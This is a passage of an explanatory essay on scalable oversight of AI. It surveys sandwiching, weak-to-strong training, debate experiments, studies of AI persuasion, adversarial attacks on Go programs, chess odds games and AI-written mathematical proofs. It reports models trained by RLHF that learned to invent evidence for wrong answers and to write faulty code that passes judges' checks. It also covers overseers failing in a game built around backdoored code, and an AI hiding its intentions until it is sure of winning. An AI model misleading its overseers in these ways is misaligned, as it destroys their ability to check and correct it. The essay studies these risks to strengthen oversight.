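One design, called sandwiching, uses an AI whose ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less skilled group tries to match the more skilled one with the AI's help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version in which people worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. So people can benefit from an adviser they can't fully trust, although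 an unreliable adviser is easier to use safely than one that has learned to mislead.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human overseers with a small AI model. They trained the small model on correct answers, then used its answers, including its mistakes, to train a much larger model. For comparison, they separately trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

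A strong model can outperform its teacher because it may already have the ability and only need to learn what the task is. For example, someone with a poor ear might sort recordings of singers into in-tune and out-of-tune piles and get 60% right. A musician who listened to both piles might guess what the sorter was trying to do, and then do it much better. But if the sorter had put nearly all the jazz recordings in the wrong pile, the musician might learn to make the same mistake.

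Burns and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right, the strong model it trains gets 72%, and the same strong model would have got 80% if trained on correct answers. Training on the weak model's labels has achieved 12 of the possible 20 percentage points of improvement, which gives a score of 0.6. A score of 1 would mean that the strong model did as well as it would have with correct answers, and 0 would mean that it did no better than the weak model. A system with a high score can still be unsafe. The strong model in this example gets 28% of the questions wrong, and the score doesn't measure how serious those mistakes are.

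The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of questions about language, common sense and ethics, a version of GPT-4 trained by a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the strong model's confidence in its own answers, even when they conflicted with the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change sometimes made results worse when the teacher and student were closer in ability.

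In chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, though they could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. Burns and colleagues got better results by adding two models of intermediate size, each of which trained the next. This supports overseeing a superior system through a chain of gradually more capable ones, but the approach helped only slightly with the language questions.

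The worst results came from predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer, a task much closer to the way companies train AI assistants. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Training them first on the conversations, without people's preferences, improved recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, which was encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that this might not apply to a superhuman system with human teachers. Such a system would probably have learned from a great deal of human writing, so it might be very good at predicting people's mistakes, which would make it easier for it to become a human simulator. The students had probably also seen similar questions and human answers in their earlier training, whereas a superintelligence might know things that no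 person had ever written down.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the main finding with mathematics and further experiments. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and what the training rewards. The teacher needs to be reasonably accurate and to estimate well how likely it is to be wrong, and too much training on its answers makes the student copy its errors. This advice is reasonable for supervising a system on familiar questions but hard to follow when people don't know how accurate they are.

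### Judging a debate without seeing the evidence

Weak-to-strong training is meant to make a strong model behave well even when its judge makes mistakes, while debate between two AI systems is meant to reduce those mistakes. The mathematical theory of debate relies on strong assumptions about the judge, so researchers have also tested how well real judges perform.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text.

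To see what the second debater added, Khan and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judges chose the right answer in the following percentages of cases:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
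| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Random guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the AI judge learned almost nothing from a consultant. People were better judges throughout, and they had some sense of when they could trust their verdicts. When the researchers kept only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

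Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that a separate model rated most convincing. This made the AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. Choosing the most convincing argument helped the right answer more than the wrong one when debaters could attack each other's arguments, but it helped the wrong answer more when there was no opponent to object.

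The design depended on the program that checked quotations, because without it a debater could have invented a different story in which its answer was right. In a dispute about a new drug, the equivalent might be laboratory results that the judge had good reason to trust. If the only evidence were a calculation that one of the AI systems claimed to have done, the judge would have no reliable basis for a decision.

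*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge can see all the evidence but is less able to reason about it. This is closer to the position people would be in with a superintelligence. The judges were AI models of different strengths, and the nine sets of questions included mathematics, logic and college-level science.

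Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge, most judges also did better with a debate than without help, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. But even a weak judge did best when the researchers gave it the article.

When no information was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Of the two judges that Kenton and colleagues thought most informative, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The weakest judge did worse with a debate, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments. This seriously limits the earlier success, since it suggests that debate had helped mainly by passing on facts the judge couldn't see.

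Kenton and colleagues then let the consultant argue for whichever answer it thought was right, as an ordinary AI assistant would. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions that came without an article or pictures. The judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed with it would catch none of its mistakes but still be right on 84% of these questions, which might look like good supervision. Judges caught many more mistakes when a second AI argued against the first, though they also rejected more correct answers.

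More persuasive debaters made the judges slightly more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues found. Both teams instructed existing models to argue, rather than training them to win debates. Those models had been trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at misleading judges. A system trained through millions of attempts to mislead a judge could be much better at it.

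Later work on debate is encouraging but doesn't settle this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports debates on subjective questions, held after researchers measured what the models already believed. The results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the paper calls them preliminary and leaves open whether they will hold for highly capable AI. Judges have prior beliefs too, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats people's preference for evidence that fits their beliefs as a challenge for this kind of oversight.

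### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Companies commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the assistant's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. This resembles how people train the AI in the vault example, and it carries the same risk that a wrong answer will get a high rating because it looks right.

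Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They asked 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges could read the passages and run the programs, but they had little time. They judged work from the same AI models before and after RLHF.

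For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried feedback based on ratings of answers to this kind of question and feedback based on users' general preferences between chatbots. The table shows how often people approved of answers, how often their verdicts were mistaken, and how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| | Reading, specific feedback | Reading, general feedback | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
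| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +18.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. After the models were trained with specific feedback, people misjudged their answers on the reading task more than half the time. The models had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers and to argue for them consistently. Their programs became harder to read, and some were partly wrong but still passed every test the judges thought of.

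The models were small even for 2024, and the judges had little time. Wen and colleagues also had too few human ratings to train the programming model in the usual way, so they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This made cheating easy, but it was fairly close to how the judges checked programs, since they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The reward matched people's verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

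Other people had established the right reading answers by taking as long as they needed, and a larger set of tests exposed the faulty programs, so the judges' mistakes were not due to knowledge beyond their comprehension. The experiment shows that training can widen the gap between what is right and what a hurried judge believes, even if the AI's ability doesn't improve. An overseer with more time or better tools might have closed that gap.

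One such tool is a probe, which checks the numbers inside a neural network, rather than its written output, for signs of a wrong answer. If an AI knows that its answer is false, a probe might detect this without relying on the AI's honesty. A probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models. Those models may not have known that their answers were wrong, in which case the probe had nothing to detect. The AI in the vault knows that its answer is false, so this result doesn't show that a probe would fail to reveal the missing diamond.

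### How oversight changes as the gap grows

An overseer who can manage today's AI might fail with a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly the chance of success falls as AI becomes more capable. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated both sides with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players.

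If one player's score is d points lower than the other's, the usual formula gives that player this chance of winning:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players each have a 50% chance of winning. A player 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, one 400 behind wins about 9%, and one 800 behind wins about 1%.

A system's skill at a particular game doesn't necessarily improve as much as its general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each system a separate score for its skill at overseeing or at evading oversight. In their model, very weak systems all do equally badly because they can't play the game at all. Beyond that level, skill rises steadily with general ability until no further improvement is possible, as with a perfect player of tic-tac-toe. If the overseer's skill rises faster than the other side's, a large difference in general ability may do little harm.

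They applied the model to a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chances of success were:

| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

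The chances of successful oversight fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger. The differences between the games matter as much as this general decline. An overseer who can choose would do well to structure as many decisions as possible like a debate, in which two sides present arguments, and to avoid situations that resemble a wargame.

None of these chances would be good enough for a system that could cause a disaster. Even in debate, oversight would fail nearly half the time. But the figures come from particular games and from a model of how skill changes with general ability, so we can't use them to estimate the chance of controlling a superintelligence. Overseers in the real world may also be able to set rules that favor them, for example by denying the system Internet access or checking its work several times.

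### Winning an argument without superior knowledge

An AI could also defeat its overseer by persuading them to approve something dangerous. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human experts in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

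The AI systems moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters did worse than the AI systems even though they included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, an AI increased donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers increased them by about 7 pence.

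The AI systems won mainly because they could write more and, like Vinge's imaginary prisoner, were faster than the humans. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached to compete with it. The unrestricted systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12.

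Being persuasive is therefore different from having knowledge that people can't follow. The policies were ordinary political questions, and the AI systems persuaded people with claims that people could understand. Whether the claims were true made surprisingly little difference. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and how strongly people suspected the other side of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A system can persuade people of something false without any special knowledge, and a system that had discovered a law of physics nobody understands might still be unable to persuade people to do what it wanted.

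The people in these conversations had no strong reason to check what they read. An engineer deciding whether to connect an AI to a power station could take a week, ask colleagues and consult another AI. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared within about five months. But an overseer may need to make only one mistake, and someone persuaded for just an afternoon could approve a dangerous request in that time.

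*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tests more directly whether people are harder to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. When people were unsure of an answer, AI models could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but people started with at least 90% confidence in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, and the paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

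These findings are relevant to the failures that Wen and colleagues observed, although they come from different kinds of conversation. They also help explain why a lone adviser is much harder to judge than a pair of debaters. A person can't check 37 claims in a few minutes, but an opposing AI could check them in seconds and point out the worst.

### Oversight without an answer key

In every experiment that measured whether judges were right, the judges lacked information, time or ability, but some other person or procedure supplied the correct answers. Khan and colleagues chose debate questions on which everyone who had read the story without a time limit agreed. Kenton and colleagues used existing sets of questions with known answers. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues used an average of 34 tests per program to determine whether it was correct.

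Burns and colleagues recognised this limit, pointing out that nobody would have the correct answers to questions that only a superhuman system could solve. They also used correct answers to compare methods during development, although they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks to reduce the risk of choosing methods that only happened to suit the tests. Having the correct answers can help considerably. When they stopped training at the student's most accurate point, which they could identify only by checking its answers, it recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks than at the end of training. People training a superintelligence on questions they couldn't answer would have no such way to tell when to stop.

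For some questions, people could find out the answer later. Anyone can check an AI's prediction of next month's rainfall by measuring the rain. Researchers could also set problems whose answers they know but the judges don't. In the vault example, they could hide the diamond themselves, set up a false picture and see whether the reporter says the diamond is gone. A human simulator that knew only what the judges could see would fail this test. But researchers can set up only the tricks they think of, so a reporter that passed might still not reveal a theft that only the AI knew how to carry out.

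## Chess and Go, where machines already know more than people

Board games let researchers study a large knowledge gap and still know who was right. The best chess and Go programs have been far stronger than any person for years, and the result of a game shows who played better even if nobody can follow the thinking behind the moves. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, a new version that had learned by playing against itself, won 89 games to 11 against the version that had beaten Ke.

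People might lose to a program even if they could understand the knowledge behind its moves. A better test of whether that knowledge is beyond human comprehension is to try to teach it to the people most likely to be able to learn it.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many close matches between concepts in its neural network and those that human players use. The rules of chess probably make some ideas useful to any strong player, human or machine.

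Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers, which is high when the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered, and required that at every step

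w · z⁺ ≥ w · z⁻

Here w stands for the weights, z⁺ for the network's numbers in the preferred sequence, and z⁻ for its numbers at the same step of a worse one. They reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero was avoiding, such as the loss of a piece. Among the weights that met these conditions, they chose those with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. Suppose two of the numbers are 5 and 2 in the preferred sequence, and 1 and 2 in the worse one. Only the first number differs, so the second gets a weight of zero.

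Many of the resulting concepts were familiar, or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns in human games did, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder. Less than 1.8% of the concepts passed both tests.

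Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each looked for the best move in 12 or 16 positions, studied the moves AlphaZero had calculated for those positions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
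|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time drew the pawn forward, which weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. A strong player can follow this once shown the moves, but would be unlikely to look for it. The grandmaster who studied this concept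 solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The study is very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. No grandmaster took both tests without the lesson in between, so the improvement may partly reflect easier puzzles, or players realising that they should look for strange moves.

The researchers showed the grandmasters only concepts that a weaker program had already learned, so the study can't rule out that AlphaZero has concepts people can't learn. It also doesn't show that the 97.6% of concepts that failed this test were unteachable, because a concept could also fail if it was useless or if the weaker program already knew it. And the weaker program was another version of AlphaZero, which might easily learn something that a person never could.

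### How professional Go players improved

Professional Go players have had years to study with superhuman programs, so any lasting benefit should show up in their games. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman program, estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they chose and after the best move it could find. If the best move gave a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

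The scores changed little for 66 years. They rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from known sequences of moves.

Go players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at moves that memory couldn't explain. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the rest still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations improved as well. The players seem to have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions.

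The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and comparing play before and after 2016 can't prove that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on top players, describes a natural experiment that makes a causal link more likely. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The results may also be biased because KataGo graded the moves, and professionals who trained with similar programs may have picked up habits that KataGo shares, including bad ones.

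The same review reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600.

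So people can learn a lot from a superior system without catching up with it. That leaves them better off than the chimpanzee, but it does little to help an overseer judge the system's most advanced decisions.

### The ring that KataGo could not see

A program can be much better than people at Go overall but worse in particular situations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained solely to beat KataGo. This program is a weak player by ordinary standards, but it wins by exploiting a specific mistake that KataGo makes.

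Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until too late to save it, although a competent human would see the danger.

The attack could beat KataGo even when the program tried out ten million possible continuations before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

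KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this worked. A new attacker, also using rings, won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers added more examples in February 2024, but another new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo made 65,536 trials per move. The training helped, since attackers had won more often against the undefended program. But by mid-2024 KataGo still had the weakness, even though people find the positions easy to play correctly.

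KataGo's weakness is good evidence against the idea that a system with superior knowledge must be superior everywhere. People who wanted to stop such a system might be able to exploit a weakness it had not detected. But researchers found KataGo's weakness by training another program against copies of it, with as many attempts as they needed. People could do the same with a dangerous AI only if they had a copy they could safely experiment on and started early enough.

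The weakness is a problem for people who rely on the system. KataGo could beat every professional for years and still lose to someone who knew how to exploit it. An AI running a power station might likewise have an excellent record until somebody deliberately created a situation it couldn't handle.

### How much is an extra queen worth?

The ring attack makes up for weaker play with a trick. Chess players have long used a more straightforward method, called odds, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. Odds games can measure how much extra material a weaker player needs to beat a stronger one.

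Elo ratings provide a starting point. Players gain points when they do better than their ratings predict and lose points when they do worse. The formula given earlier turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. Consider someone rated 1,100 who plays an engine, as chess programs are also known, rated 3,500:

- The gap is 3,500 − 1,100 = 2,400 points.
- Dividing by 400 gives 6.
- The chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 10⁶), or about one in a million.

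The formula predicts a score in which a draw counts as half a win. Nobody has played the millions of games needed to test such a prediction directly, so the prediction relies on ratings from games between players closer in strength.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played against the engine Stockfish 14. He estimated his own rating at about 1,100, and the engine's estimated rating was 3,549. The Elo formula gave him a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. He thought his true chance was probably lower, and that any win would come from stumbling on a bug.

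One man won nine games out of ten against Stockfish when it played without its queen. Chess players commonly count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so he started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. He avoided complicated positions and exchanged pieces whenever he could. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 points against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

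When he removed Stockfish's two bishops instead, he won about half the games, though he describes only four of them. A rook is worth one point less than two bishops, but removing one helped him far less. He lost about 20 games before he drew one, and needed about 30 more to get a win. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game. Until then he was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and it often won back much of his advantage in that time. With only a knight removed, he lost every game.

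The value of a material advantage therefore depends on the player's skill. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player at the level of an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even with an extra queen, because he made so many mistakes.

Robert Miles compared people fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that the details of the fight didn't matter because the amateur was bound to lose. Titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish. He is right that the more intelligent side can lose if the other side has a large enough advantage. As he acknowledges, his games don't show what would be equivalent to an extra queen in a conflict with an AI.

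### Engines that learned to play with missing pieces

Stockfish was also an easier opponent than it might have been. Titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than an engine when playing with a handicap, because a grandmaster could choose traps that a particular opponent would find hard. Engines have since become much better at playing with a handicap.

The Leela Chess Zero project, which develops an open-source program based on AlphaZero, found that its ordinary networks played badly with pieces missing. The project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that they played especially badly when bishops were missing, neglecting weaknesses among their pawns almost as if the bishops were still there. The project then trained networks specifically for these positions. Their training opponents were networks that imitate human players, according to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*,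 an analysis of the new program's games.

According to the same comment, the program until recently played worse if it spent too long searching for the objectively best move. It found the correct replies to its own most promising moves and abandoned those moves, even though a human opponent might never have found the replies. To win from a losing position, the program needed accurate predictions of human mistakes as well as knowledge of chess.

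With its queen missing, Leela performed at a rating between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on how much time its opponents had. Titotal's rating for 'rapid' games on Lichess, the website where Leela plays, was 1,600. Even if Leela played at 2,000, the rating formula would give him only about a 9% chance of winning, whereas he had beaten Stockfish 90% of the time with the same advantage. The two ratings may not be exactly comparable, but the difference between 9% and 90% is too large for that to explain all of it.

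*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* gives several reasons to think that Leela's results on Lichess overstate its strength. People who win regularly tend to stop playing or choose a harder challenge, while people who lose keep trying. Leela moves quickly, which tempts people to hurry too. They may also give up too soon, since the games don't affect their ratings and they can always ask for another game.

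Practice and a larger advantage still help human players. One strong player, with a Lichess rating of about 2,470 for fast games, lost his first few games against Leela when it played without its queen, but after about 70 games he had won more than half the points. Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat Leela after about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. He simplified the game by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few moves available that he could check each one for danger.

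### Nineteen players in Jerusalem

A tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a stricter test than casual online games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 19 strong players competed in person for prize money, so they had good reason to try and little opportunity to cheat. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela played quickly on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once.

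Leela started 31 of the 38 games without a rook, and won 18 of these, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166 and included two international masters. Counting draws as half a win, Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player about 155 points stronger than the opposition, so Leela without a rook performed about as well as a person rated 2,321 with all their pieces.

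Small mistakes were enough to lose the advantage of an extra rook. Lichess gives players an accuracy score based on an engine's analysis of their moves. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. The five winners found ways to simplify the position, as titotal had done against Stockfish. The players were generally young, and the Leela Chess Zero team suspects that many were better than their ratings. The team estimates that in long games a player rated about 2,400 would be an even match for Leela without a rook, and a player rated about 2,600 would be an even match for Leela without a knight.

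Leela did far better when the games were much faster. Playing without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine, most of them with three minutes per player. Its performance rating was 2,909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. People overseeing a more capable system would also do well to insist on time to think, if the situation allows it.

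The newer programs are consistent with titotal's argument that a large enough advantage can defeat a better player, and the beginner who beat Leela when it played without bishops and knights supports it. But the newer programs also show that people can't work out how large an advantage they need from games against an engine that wasn't trained to exploit human mistakes. An amateur was comfortable against Stockfish without its queen, but under the same rules and with the same handicap, the newer programs seriously challenged much stronger players. An organisation that tested its safeguards against one AI could similarly misjudge whether they would work against the next, even if the new system had no more resources.

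### How a conflict with AI would differ from a game

Leela can't put its missing rook back on the board, take two turns in a row or bribe its opponent. Both players know all the rules, see the whole board and know that the game has started. Titotal points out that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. One of his readers added that an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so people might never get to use their initial advantage. The value of a chess piece therefore doesn't measure how much power an AI could gain from what it knew.

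Chess and Go also involve no unknown laws of nature. A grandmaster who doesn't understand AlphaZero's bishop move already knows every rule that makes it a good move, whereas the householder who saw the blueprint of an air conditioner did not know the physics that made it work. The grandmaster can also confirm that the move is good by playing through the possible replies. The difficulty is the number of possibilities and knowing which ones to examine. Games are therefore good evidence of what superior calculation and judgement can achieve, but almost no evidence about strong uncontainability, in which a strategy works because of facts people don't have.

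Superior knowledge is also unusually easy to recognise in a game. Ke Jie didn't need to understand AlphaGo's moves to know that he had lost, and Leela's opponents could predict that it would try to checkmate them, but not which moves it would make. But if an AI recommended a new economic policy, people might wait ten years for the result and still disagree about whether it had succeeded.

Other differences favour people. A chess player has to accept the opponent's next move, while an AI's overseers can refuse to carry out its plan, ask colleagues for help or switch it off, as long as they still control the equipment. A computer crash would also count as a win for people trying to stop a dangerous AI, but it doesn't necessarily win a chess game. When Leela's computer crashed during one of the Jerusalem games, in which Leela was missing both knights, the organisers recorded a draw. The position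 was level, though probably too difficult for the human player to hold.

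## AI results in mathematics, science and software that people struggle to check

An AI's knowledge is harder for people to judge in mathematics than in chess. Everyone can see the result of a chess game, but mathematicians may need months to decide whether a new proof is right, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 families, and each may contain a main result, some consequences and an alternative proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

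Some of the claims would be major discoveries if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Another manuscript is about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, certain solutions of an equation all lie on a line at 1/2. The manuscript makes the weaker claim that none lies beyond 7/8.

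### How many of the proofs are right

Only some of OpenAI's results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better explanations and citations in future releases.

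OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired proofs, corrected claims and stated assumptions more clearly in 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI credits an internal audit with catching the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

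These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but the error rate is still unknown because mathematicians have not yet worked through most of the others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a Lean proof. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

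### The Navier–Stokes claim

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a more famous result from the same model. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a flow that starts smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so such a "singularity" would mean the equations no longer described them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

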